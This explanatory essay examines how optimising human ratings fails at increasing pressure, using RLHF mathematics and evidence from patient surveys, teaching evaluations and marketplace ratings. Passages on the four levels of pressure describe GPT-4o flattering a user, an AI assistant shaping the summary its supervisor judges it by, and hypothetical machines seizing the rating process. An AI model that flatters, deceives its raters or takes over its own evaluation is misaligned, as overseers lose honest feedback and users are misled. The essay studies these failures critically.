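# Optimising Human Approval Ratings a Little and a Lot: How the Failures Change with the Pressure

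## Human ratings, and how hard they are optimised

A human rating is any recorded judgement of approval by a person, such as the stars a guest gives a hotel, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a patient's reply to a satisfaction survey, or a choice of the better of two texts. Organisations collect ratings because what they would rather know is slow or expensive to measure, and sometimes can't be measured at all. A hospital wants its patients to be healthy years from now, a university wants its students to have learned something, and a company that runs a chatbot should want answers that serve its users' considered interests, even when the users would have preferred to hear something else. Health, learning and considered interests are examples of true value, the thing a rating stands in for. The rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the true value.

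A proxy does little damage until people act on it, for example when a manager promotes the best-reviewed staff or engineers train a model to give answers that users approve of. Any such process favours options with high ratings, both those that are good and those whose ratings err in their favour. This general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

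If every guest adds half a star out of politeness, all the hotels' ratings are too high, but their ranking stays the same. More generally, a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant ranks every option correctly (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). Selection can exploit only errors that differ between options. Some of these are random, such as the effect of a guest's mood on the day, and average out with more raters. Adding raters doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share, such as taking a confident tone for accuracy. It only gives a more precise average, which still includes the mistake.

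Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high ratings, relative to no selection. Researchers disagree about whether heavy pressure produces larger versions of the failures seen under light pressure or different kinds of failure.

### Optimising "a little bit"

One version of that dispute appears in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a written dialogue from November of that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, and that a machine which perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. Eli Tyre could see why a machine's model of human approval would be wrong in places, and why people would lose something there. He could not see why a model that was slightly off, in a predictable direction, would be catastrophic.

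John Wentworth answered that "a little off" misdescribes the problem. Wentworth considered an approximation that is slightly wrong everywhere tolerable, but argued that human ratings are close to what people want in some circumstances and wildly far from it in others, and that a strong optimiser will end up in the latter. Tyre questioned the first half of this with a personal example. At 20, Tyre had decided to maximise the number of pages read per day, and had drifted towards lighter books that went faster. Page count was a poor proxy for what Tyre wanted from reading, and ordinary effort in an ordinary situation was enough to expose it.

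Wentworth's own examples concern happiness. The happiness people report during an activity matches poorly with what they predicted beforehand or remember afterwards. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues, but remember the queues as perhaps 30% of it. People underestimate how unhappy a long commute will make them and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury. Wentworth gave several of these examples from memory, and the theme-park figures are illustrative rather than measured, but together the examples make a reasonable case that a person's approval depends heavily on when and how someone asks for it.

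Wentworth claims that optimising human ratings "a little bit", on a scale that ends with superhuman machines remaking the world, produces something like *The Good Place*, a television comedy set in a pleasant-looking afterlife that makes its residents miserable. The result would also resemble today's economy. Markets have mildly optimised for what people rate highly, predict they will enjoy and remember enjoying. Wentworth thinks this has left most people visibly well off, but often not very happy from moment to moment and not very satisfied in the longer run. Under far stronger pressure, a machine instead secures high ratings by seizing control of the rating process.

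The remark about the economy comes without data, but it can be partly tested against satisfaction scores from hospitals, universities and marketplaces. The prediction about powerful machines rests on a chain of assumptions about how they would reason, so it has to be examined as an argument. Both depend on how hard ratings are optimised, which the dialogue describes only informally. Two people who agree on every fact about an institution could still disagree over whether it has optimised its ratings "a little bit" or a lot.

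### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimise a rating is best-of-n, which means producing n options and keeping the one with the highest rating. A traveller who looks at four hotels and books the one with the most stars is using best-of-4. At n = 1 there is no selection. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser, even best-of-4 made people prefer the answers by a significant margin.

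To compare best-of-4 with best-of-1,000, or with some other procedure altogether, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far the optimised choices have moved from the unoptimised ones. Take every option y that a process could produce. Let p(y) be its probability without selection and q(y) its probability with selection. Then

KL = the sum over all y of q(y) × ln [q(y) / p(y)],

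which is the average of ln(q/p) over the options that the selecting process actually delivers. The unit is the nat. Zero nats means that selection changed nothing. Suppose a process discards everything outside the best-rated half and picks at random from what remains. Each surviving option is now twice as likely as before, so the KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only the best-rated hundredth makes each survivor a hundred times as likely, and costs ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

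Best-of-n is a softer filter than that, because the winner of a hundred draws often falls outside the top hundredth. The standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and a few lines are enough to derive it. Give every possible option a rank u between 0 (worst-rated) and 1 (best-rated), so that without selection the ranks spread evenly over the interval. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an option at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor is ln n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average value of ln u, and that last average works out at −1/n.

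If ratings follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected rating exceeds the average by an amount that depends only on n and the spread. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, by Gwern Branwen, gives this amount as 1.03 standard deviations for four draws and 2.51 for a hundred. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations, which is 3.24 at n = 1,000.

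| Options rated (n) | Pressure (nats) | Winner's expected rating, in standard deviations above average | Part of that lead that is real, if half the variance in ratings is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 100 options to 1,000 takes ten times the effort and adds 2.3 nats, but it raises the winner's score by less than the first four options did. With 10,000 options, the winner's score reaches only about 3.85.

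The last column of the table shows how selection divides its effort between value and error. It uses a result from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Suppose a rating is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected true value of an option with a given rating is the average true value plus a fixed share of the option's lead, and the share is

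Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)].

When true quality and rating error have equal variances, on average half of the winner's lead is real and half is error, whether n is 4 or 1,000. A buyer who takes the rating at face value will therefore tend to overestimate the winner's quality, and by more as n grows. A wider search still gets the buyer a better result on average, because the real half of the lead grows too.

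In this model, then, more selection never lowers the true value. Gao and colleagues point this out because their own experiments, which used a large model in place of human judgement, gave a different result. The true value rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy was still rising. Either the errors did not follow the assumed distribution, or something other than independent noise contributed to the result. Overoptimisation is the name for the range in which the rating still rises while the true value falls. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model still scores well on new examples, but the proxy that scores them is no longer a good measure of the true value.

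Even without overoptimisation, the top-rated option becomes less likely to be the best one as the number of options grows. If the correlation between rating and true value is 0.25, the higher-rated of two options is the better one 58% of the time, but the top-rated of twenty is the best only 11% of the time. Branwen's simulations also show that for the top-rated option to have an even chance of being the best, the correlation must be about 0.58 with four options and 0.91 with a hundred. In the table's half-error case, where the correlation is 0.71, the chance falls below even with more than six options. The top-rated hotel of a hundred is still very probably a good one, though, so somebody who only needs a good hotel loses little by choosing it.

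Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. The formula is close when the same option is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, as with long written answers, but it can be far too high when there are few options. Suppose an employer is choosing between two shift patterns that are equally likely at the start. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, because after a handful of draws the better pattern is almost certain to have appeared and further draws change almost nothing.

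Beirami and colleagues proved a second limit. The highest-rated of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 100. By that measure, most of the possible improvement over an ordinary draw comes from the first few draws.

### Repeated rounds

Institutions usually choose among a handful of options, build on the winner, and choose again. Few ever choose among a thousand at once, but repeated small choices add up to much stronger selection than the size of any one choice suggests. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training language models, uses the fact that applying best-of-n to the results of best-of-n is equivalent to applying best-of-n² to the original options. After M rounds, the total is equivalent to best-of-nᴹ.

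If each round picks the best of four options and builds on the previous winner, the optimisation pressure is 0.64 nats after one round, 1.84 after two and 3.17 after three. After five rounds it is 5.93 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 options, and after ten rounds it is 12.9 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about a million. Each round after the first adds up to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, roughly twice what the first adds. A series of modest comparisons can therefore reach a pressure that no single comparison could plausibly reach.

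The equivalence holds only if each round's new options are, on the whole, as highly rated as the previous round's winners. Language models can come close to this, because training can teach a model to produce typical winners directly, as Sessa and colleagues set out to do. A hotel chain that copies its best-reviewed branch comes less close, because the copy lacks the manager who made the original popular and so loses some of the gain.

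Repeated rounds of selection with fresh ratings tend to remove the effects of luck and accumulate whatever reliably pleases raters, whether or not it benefits them. Suppose a hotel chain copies the practices of its highest-rated branches. If a branch won because its guests happened to be in a good mood, copying it gains nothing, and ratings from new guests will correct the mistake. But if it won by asking for reviews at check-in, before anyone has slept in the beds, the trick will keep working when other branches copy it.

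### What KL leaves out

A KL figure measures how selective a process was, but not what it had to select from. If average patient ratings across four clinics have a standard deviation of a twentieth of a star, best-of-4 gains about a twentieth of a star. If the standard deviation is a full star, it gains about a star. The KL is 0.64 nats in both cases. Wide variety raises the possible benefit and arguably the danger as well, since nobody has checked the ratings of unusual options against their true value.

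KL also does not reflect how capable the searcher is. Best-of-n searches blindly, drawing samples and keeping the one that scores highest, whereas a searcher with knowledge of what raters like can aim for it directly. Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a model's behaviour increase KL without affecting the rating, while very small, well-aimed changes can alter the behaviour a great deal and add almost no KL. In their experiments reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher scores, used far more KL than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. They conclude that KL is a sound measure within one method of optimisation but should not be used to compare methods. OpenAI's researchers had earlier made the same point, writing that "not all nats are equal". In tasks such as summarising text, they had typically been able to take reinforcement learning to about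 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need some 60,000 samples to reach the same figure, but that would not mean the two methods had optimised equally hard.

Wahi shows the difficulty precisely with a small counterexample. A process produces three outputs with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the rating mistakenly awards one point to the second. Raising the probability of the first output to 70% and lowering each of the others to 15% is a move of 0.280 nats, and it reduces the average undeserved score from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second output from 33% to 40% at the expense of the third is a move of only 0.013 nats, but it increases the undeserved score to 0.40. The change in score depended on where the error lay and whether the process could reach it, rather than on the distance from the starting point.

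KL distance does give some assurance, and Wahi also calculates how much. If the error in a rating can vary only within a range of width M, a process that has moved d nats can have changed the average error by at most M × √(d/2). For best-of-4, this is 0.56 of the full range. The bound reaches the full range at only 2 nats, roughly best-of-19, and from there KL no longer provides a guarantee against bad ratings.

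The calculation treats each option's rating as fixed and considers only how often each option occurs. Its most serious omission is that a process can change how people rate it. A garage that asks for a review before the customer has driven the car home gets better reviews for the same repairs. This is gaming the rater, which means raising the rating by changing what the rater believes, feels or can see, without doing better. A change in when the garage asks may be very small when measured in nats. Yet once a process can influence its raters, its ratings partly reflect that influence, and more selection may increase the influence instead of improving the work.

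### Reward models and RLHF

Chatbots are the most deliberate case of optimising human ratings, and the one researchers have measured most closely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source over one that names Jacob Zuma. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. It usually gives each answer a score and assumes that the probability of a person preferring an answer with score A to one with score B depends only on the difference, as 1/(1 + e^−(A−B)).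 A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a two-point lead to 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model, standing in for people, scores highly. Developers commonly subtract a penalty, so that training maximises the average score minus τ × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model has moved from the original and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

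This arrangement uses two proxies. Human choices stand in for true value, and Liu and colleagues describe those choices as noisy, subjective and different from person to person. The reward model stands in for the choices and adds its own errors. Training can exploit errors in either proxy. Improving the reward model reduces only the errors it adds, and even a perfect reward model would reproduce every error that raters share.

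Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n exactly solves the same kind of penalised problem as RLHF. In this problem, the score is essentially the logarithm of an option's rank, and the weight on the penalty is 1/(n − 1), so a larger n is equivalent to a weaker penalty. The weight is a third at n = 4 and about a thousandth at n = 1,000.

### Four levels of pressure

No single number captures spread, skill and influence over the rater, so a coarser division into four levels is more useful for practical comparison. The levels are based on who makes the options, what stops the process, and whether the process can influence the rater. The boundaries between them are a working convention.

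Mild optimisation is a choice among a few human-made options. For example, a clinic tries four ways of booking appointments and keeps the one its patients rate highest. Staff designed all four for ordinary reasons, not to exploit the survey, and the optimisation pressure is at most 0.64 nats. The likely failure is that the clinic neglects things patients do not notice or do not think to mention.

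In moderate optimisation, a system trains on ratings within limits, such as a KL penalty or a fixed number of training steps. The options now come from a model that has already learned what raters reward. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this powerful and encouraged it. Lambert attributes this type of behaviour, which requires no plan to deceive anyone, to preference data that give too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy and due uncertainty.

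Optimisation is strong when a system that can influence its rater is trained until its ratings stop rising. For example, an AI research assistant might carry out an analysis and also write the summary by which a busy supervisor judges it, with training continuing for as long as the supervisor's approval rises. Early in the dialogue, Tyre argues that raters mark down the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training gradually turns accidental misstatements into increasingly sophisticated deception. The dialogue gives no experimental evidence for this argument.

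At the extreme level, a system can take over the rating process. The examples are hypothetical. In one of Wentworth's, a machine locks its raters into mechanical suits that force their fingers onto the thumbs-up button. In another, it takes over the rating software and fills the database with approvals. The ratings are then perfect, but they no longer depend on the true value at all.

A training run has a starting model, a record of its steps and a measurable KL, so one can usually say which of these descriptions it fits. Institutions have nothing comparable. To compute the KL of a hospital's policies, one would need to know how likely each policy would have been if the hospital had never surveyed its patients. An observer can still find out how many alternatives the managers considered, how many times they built on the last winner, whether their pay depends on the result, and whether staff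 have any say over who fills in the survey and when. This is enough for a rough ranking, in which an editor who picks the more popular of two headlines applies less pressure than a company that retrains its recommendation software every night on the reactions of millions of users. It is not enough to tell whether ten years of hospital bonuses tied to survey scores amount to more or less pressure than a cautious round of RLHF, because the hospital moves in small steps with few options at each one, but it has taken many steps and its staff talk to the raters every day.

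Wentworth's example, the economy, has the same problem. Sellers have copied one another's successes for generations and used advertising to influence buyers. By the arithmetic of repeated rounds, that could add up to many nats, far more than a choice among a few options would give. It is "a little bit" of optimisation only compared with what a superhuman optimiser might do. Wentworth's phrase therefore covers the mild and moderate levels and parts of the strong one, and failures in today's markets may come from any of them.

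## What satisfaction scores miss in hospitals, universities and marketplaces

Hospitals, universities and online marketplaces rewarded high ratings long before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings, and their records help show what ratings miss. Ratings have to be compared with something that the rater's stated opinion does not determine, such as death records, an exam taken a year later, or a record of how much a procedure hurt at the time. Another rating may contain the same mistake.

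### Experienced, remembered and predicted happiness

People who fill in a satisfaction survey are reporting a memory. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues compared such memories with reports people gave during the experience. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes one of their experiments. Volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful. When asked which trial they would repeat, a clear majority chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and half a minute more.

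Results like this led to the peak-end rule, according to which people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense and final moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether a clinic could use this rule. They recruited 682 outpatients in Ontario who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Every minute, each patient rated their pain from 0 to 10 on a screen. Once the camera was fully inserted, staff opened a sealed envelope containing a random instruction. They finished as usual for half the patients, and for the other half they left the tip of the camera in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time had no medical purpose but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure.

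The patients with the longer procedure reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5) and about the same pain at the worst moment (8.0 against 8.1). Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group. When patients ranked the colonoscopy among other unpleasant experiences, such as two days in bed with flu, 8% of those who had the longer procedure put it last, compared with 14% of the other group.

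The patients' remembered discomfort correlated most strongly with their average pain over the whole procedure (0.56), followed by their peak pain (0.44) and their pain in the final minutes (0.33). Its correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.10, even though a longer procedure generally meant more pain in total. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled many such studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found that the peak-end effect was large, and stronger than the effect of duration.

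The ending does not always matter as much as the name "peak-end rule" implies. *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* reports a similar trial, in which 47 people did two extra minutes of gentler exercise at the end of a fitness test. Their worst moment accounted for 43% of the variation in how breathless they remembered being, and the final moment explained no more of it. Back (2025) found that the influence of peaks and endings on remembered well-being also depended on whether people judged a period as a whole or answered a more specific question.

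The same 47 people also predicted how breathless another test would make them. Their worst moment accounted for only 16% of the variation in those predictions, so even a vivid recent experience was a loose guide to what they expected. Predictions can also be consistently wrong in one direction. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported in 1998 that young academics expected that being denied tenure (a permanent post) would make them unhappy for years, but academics who had been denied it were about as happy as those who had received it. Customers buy something based on how they predict it will feel and rate it based on how they remember it, and either can differ from what they experienced.

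The extra minutes of colonoscopy count as gaming the rater if the clinic's true goal is comfort, because they improved the rating by adding a little discomfort. If the goal is health, they may do some good, since patients with milder memories may be more willing to return for screening. Over about five years, 53% of patients who had the longer procedure returned, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings. Armitage accepts the health benefit but objects that doctors would be prolonging pain without informed consent, and that asking for consent might spoil the effect.

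### Patient satisfaction and mortality

Satisfaction scores affect hospitals' income. According to Hays (2016), a patient survey made up 30% of the score that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, used to adjust hospital payments in the 2014 financial year.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is a much-cited warning about such schemes. It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year, and measured satisfaction with five questions. Four asked how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with the patient. The fifth asked for an overall rating of care from 0 to 10. The study divided respondents into quarters by their answers and compared what happened to them afterwards, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care.

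In the following year the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost 8.8% more. Death records covered 36,428 of the respondents for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. The most satisfied patients died at a rate about 26% higher than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). Since 3.8% of the group died, this would amount to roughly one extra death per hundred people. Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients often ask for tests and treatments of little benefit, that doctors often agree, and that patients are pleased with the result but exposed to its risks.

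Illness could produce the same pattern without any harm from treatment. Seriously ill people may see their doctors more, depend on them more and rate them more highly. Fenton and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding the sickest respondents, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.44. But in their data, after adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of being in the most satisfied quarter were a third higher for people who described their health as poor than for people who described it as excellent. The excess risk was also confined to the most satisfied quarter. The two middle quarters had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, neither distinguishable from no difference.

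In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) asked whether the result was spurious and gave several methodological reasons why higher scores might accompany higher mortality. A later analysis of the same survey supports their doubts. It found a significant association between satisfaction and mortality only for causes of death that good medical care can't prevent, which is more consistent with underlying illness than with bad care. More than half the respondents also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so one year's answers are an unreliable measure of the care someone received over four years.

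Most other research points the opposite way from the headline result. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the literature and found that better patient experiences went with closer adherence to treatment, better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* reports higher mortality in counties where medical facilities had lower online ratings. Like the 2012 study by Fenton and colleagues, these studies are observational and cannot establish cause. Together, they make it unlikely that satisfied patients generally get worse care. Even so, the patients in the 2012 study who rated their doctors highest did not live longer, and a hospital that relied on those ratings instead of clinical results would not have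 known this.

### Teaching evaluations and later courses

When students choose their own courses, it is hard to judge their teachers, because a popular lecturer may attract better students. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its compulsory courses. Their data cover 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007. Everyone taking introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same examination. The professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor could not raise the marks of a particular class. All the students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering.

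Carrell and West measured each calculus professor's effect twice, on students' results in calculus and on their results in later courses. On either measure, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by about 5% of a standard deviation. But different professors did well on the two measures. Senior professors' students did worse in calculus than junior lecturers' students and better in later courses.

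Students tended to give higher ratings to professors with better short-term results. When the researchers ranked professors by how effectively students thought each professor had helped them learn, the ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the professors' effect on calculus marks and −0.31 with their effect on marks in later courses. The professor with the worst later results came sixth in the evaluations.

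When student evaluations correlate negatively with professors' effects on later courses, even light selection for high evaluations is counterproductive, and no amount of it is safe. Suppose a department picks the best-evaluated of four calculus professors. That professor's evaluation will be about one standard deviation above average, so their effect on later courses will be about 0.31 standard deviations below average. The harm to each student is tiny, around 1.5% of a standard deviation in later marks, because professors differ so little in their effects.

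Students were assigned to professors at random, so the evidence is strong that professors caused the differences in marks. The evidence is weaker on how closely better marks in calculus go with worse marks in later courses. Carrell and West's rankings imply a correlation of −0.68 between professors' effects on the two, but their direct estimate implies only about −0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero. The results also may not apply elsewhere, because the students were high achievers at a military academy with unusually small classes. Carrell and West say they can only speculate about the reason for the pattern. Professors saw the examination in advance, and the less experienced ones may have kept closely to what it covered while senior colleagues taught more widely. Students may also have picked up different study habits.

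At the end of a calculus course, a student knows whether the explanations were clear and what mark to expect, but can't know how much of the material will be useful in an engineering course a year later. Even an honest and careful student would therefore misjudge the course's later usefulness, and so would the rest of the class.

### Why marketplace ratings rise

Ratings in online marketplaces have a different problem. Buyers often give high scores to work they know was bad. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large website where firms hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of workers receiving a perfect five-star rating for a job rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data, including one for short-term home rentals.

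Better work or better matching of workers to jobs could explain a rise like this. To separate real improvement from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the comments employers wrote with them. They trained a model to predict star ratings from the comments in the earliest part of their data, then applied it to comments from later years. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, while the rating predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. About a third of the increase therefore reflects more satisfied employers, and about two-thirds reflects lower standards. Using a model trained on a later, larger set of comments, the estimated share due to lower standards was 57%. A simpler check, which compared the stars given with identical sentences in 2008 and 2015, gave 52%.

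These figures rest on the assumption that employers' language stayed the same. If praise also became more effusive, the true share of the rise due to lower standards is higher. But the estimate has also changed with the method. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise to lower standards. A fair summary is that lower standards account for around half of the rise or more.

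From 2013 the website also asked employers for a second, private rating that neither the worker nor other employers would see. About 15% said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire, 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly anyone was harsher in public than in private. In March 2015 the site began publishing averages of the private scores, in batches of five so that workers could not tell who had given which score. Private scores started to rise at once, but the tone of written comments changed little. If the scores kept rising at the rate Filippas and colleagues observed, the average would reach the maximum in about seven years.

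Fear of a bad review in return can't explain this, since the site already revealed both sides' public ratings simultaneously. In a survey of employers, some said that they feared retaliation of other kinds, such as complaints, and others that they didn't want to damage someone's livelihood. Filippas and colleagues put these motives into a simple model. An employer who has received bad work reports it honestly only if

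b > c × Δw,

where b is what the employer gains from telling the truth, Δw is the pay that a worker loses by having a bad rating instead of a good one, and c is the share of that loss which comes back to the employer as guilt or trouble.

Suppose half of all workers do good work 90% of the time, the other half do so 50% of the time, and a good job is worth $100. If every employer is honest, a worker whose last rating was good can expect to earn about $19 more per job than one whose last rating was bad. Employers with a high c therefore start to give good ratings for bad work, which makes a good rating less informative and narrows the difference in pay. Even when every employer lies, the difference is still about $13, because a bad rating, if anyone gave one, would still prove that the work was bad. Inflation slows as it spreads, but nothing in the model pushes employers back towards honesty.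 The researchers add that on a five-star scale, the meaning of each score also shifts. When nearly everyone has five stars, a four-star rating becomes an insult, so considerate employers stop giving it.

Kindness to the seller is probably not the whole explanation. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) applied a similar method to more than 5 million English-language reviews on the wine site Vivino. The average rating rose from 3.67 to 3.86 between 2014 and 2020, while the ratings predicted from the written reviews stayed almost level. Wine reviewers probably had little reason to fear complaints from a vineyard or worry about its future. Reviewers with large followings, who have a reputation for accuracy to protect, raised their scores by more than ordinary users did. The rise was much smaller than on the job site, which is consistent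 with guilt and the wish to avoid complaints adding to a more general upward drift.

### Do ratings still help buyers?

A buyer without ratings has to rely on price, advertising and the seller's own account, so an imperfect rating can still be a great improvement. Even inflated ratings carry some information. Janssen and Ribar cite research that compared Uber passengers' ratings with data on how the cars had moved. Passengers preferred gentler braking and acceleration, and rated drivers accordingly. On the job site, employers who were privately dissatisfied gave lower public scores on average, and about a third to a half of the rise in stars reflected better experiences. Hiring a worker who averages three stars is therefore probably a real risk.

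Inflated ratings make sellers harder to rank because the scale stops at five. Without that limit, a uniform rise in scores would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose an employer compares four applicants by the rating each received for their latest job, and the ratings are independent. When 33% of ratings are perfect, all four applicants have a perfect score about 1% of the time. When 85% are perfect, all four do 52% of the time, and the employer can't use the ratings to choose between them. Inflation therefore weakens the optimisation pressure that buyers can apply and makes it easier for a mediocre seller to pass as an excellent one.

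The journal version of *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) concludes that ratings are effective but that their effectiveness "can deteriorate over time". That seems right. Ratings help buyers most in avoiding the worst sellers and least in choosing among the many who look perfect.

### Income and happiness

None of this settles Wentworth's broader remark that markets have left people visibly well off but not very happy. Research on income bears on it more directly, because people with more money can buy more of what markets have selected, but the results again depend on the measure. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, 2010) analysed some 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. People's ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising with income, but their emotional well-being, measured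 by yes-or-no questions about the previous day, stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Matthew Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau when an app asked 33,391 working Americans at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale.

The two sides then worked together to resolve the conflict in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), which reanalysed the app data. Among the least happy fifth or so, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among happier people it kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because most people answered yes to their questions about happiness, which left no room to register any improvement, as in a marketplace where 85% of ratings are perfect.

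Happiness rises with income, but only slightly. Median happiness at a household income of $250,000 was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than at $15,000. In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) extended the comparison to people worth millions of dollars and found them considerably more satisfied with their lives than people on middle incomes. However, life satisfaction is an overall judgement, not a measure of how someone feels from moment to moment.

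Correlations like these may partly reflect happier people earning more, and experiments that gave people cash have had mixed results. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) found that people in seven countries who received $10,000 were happier over the next six months than people who did not. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger American trial that gave low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

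Wentworth is therefore about half right. "Not very happy" is a poor description of most Americans. In Kahneman and Deaton's survey, about 85% reported a good deal of enjoyment, smiling or happiness on the previous day, although 39% reported a lot of stress. The remark fits better with the weak return on extra money and with the long-run trend first noted by the economist Richard Easterlin. Average reported happiness in the United States has hardly risen since the 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled. But people also get used to what they have and compare themselves with richer neighbours, and either habit would produce the same trend in an economy without customer ratings. No study has isolated how much selection for approval contributes.

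### Failures to look for

At this level of pressure, the most common failure to check for is that ratings miss delayed effects. This is likely wherever people give their rating before the benefit or harm arrives, as the calculus students did. An institution can look for it by comparing ratings with results from a year or more later. The comparison is convincing only if students or patients are assigned to staff in a way that is close to random, because otherwise the highest-rated staff may have started with better students or healthier patients.

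Inflated scores need a different check, because the raters already know their experience was worse than they rated it. A manager can ask some of them privately and credibly promise that their answers will have no consequences, or check whether the same written comments now come with more stars than they used to. The private answers are useful only while the manager keeps that promise.

When staff shift their effort towards what raters notice, the problem is harder to detect, because the work raters notice may really have improved. It shows up in what staff do when their pay depends on the rating. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay was more closely tied to patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new lower back pain, though such scans seldom help. Patients may take a scan as a sign of thoroughness. Staff may also avoid doing things that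 displease raters. Doctors sometimes have to ask about drug use, or explain why a treatment the patient wants is a bad idea, and Fenton and colleagues suggest relaxing satisfaction incentives so that doctors are penalised less for those conversations.

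## What clicks miss in news headlines and social media feeds

Unlike hotel guests, readers of a news site usually don't know when they are giving a rating. The site records which headlines they click, how long they stay and what they share, and treats these actions as approval. This is revealed approval, which a company infers from what people do, as opposed to stated approval, which people express when asked.

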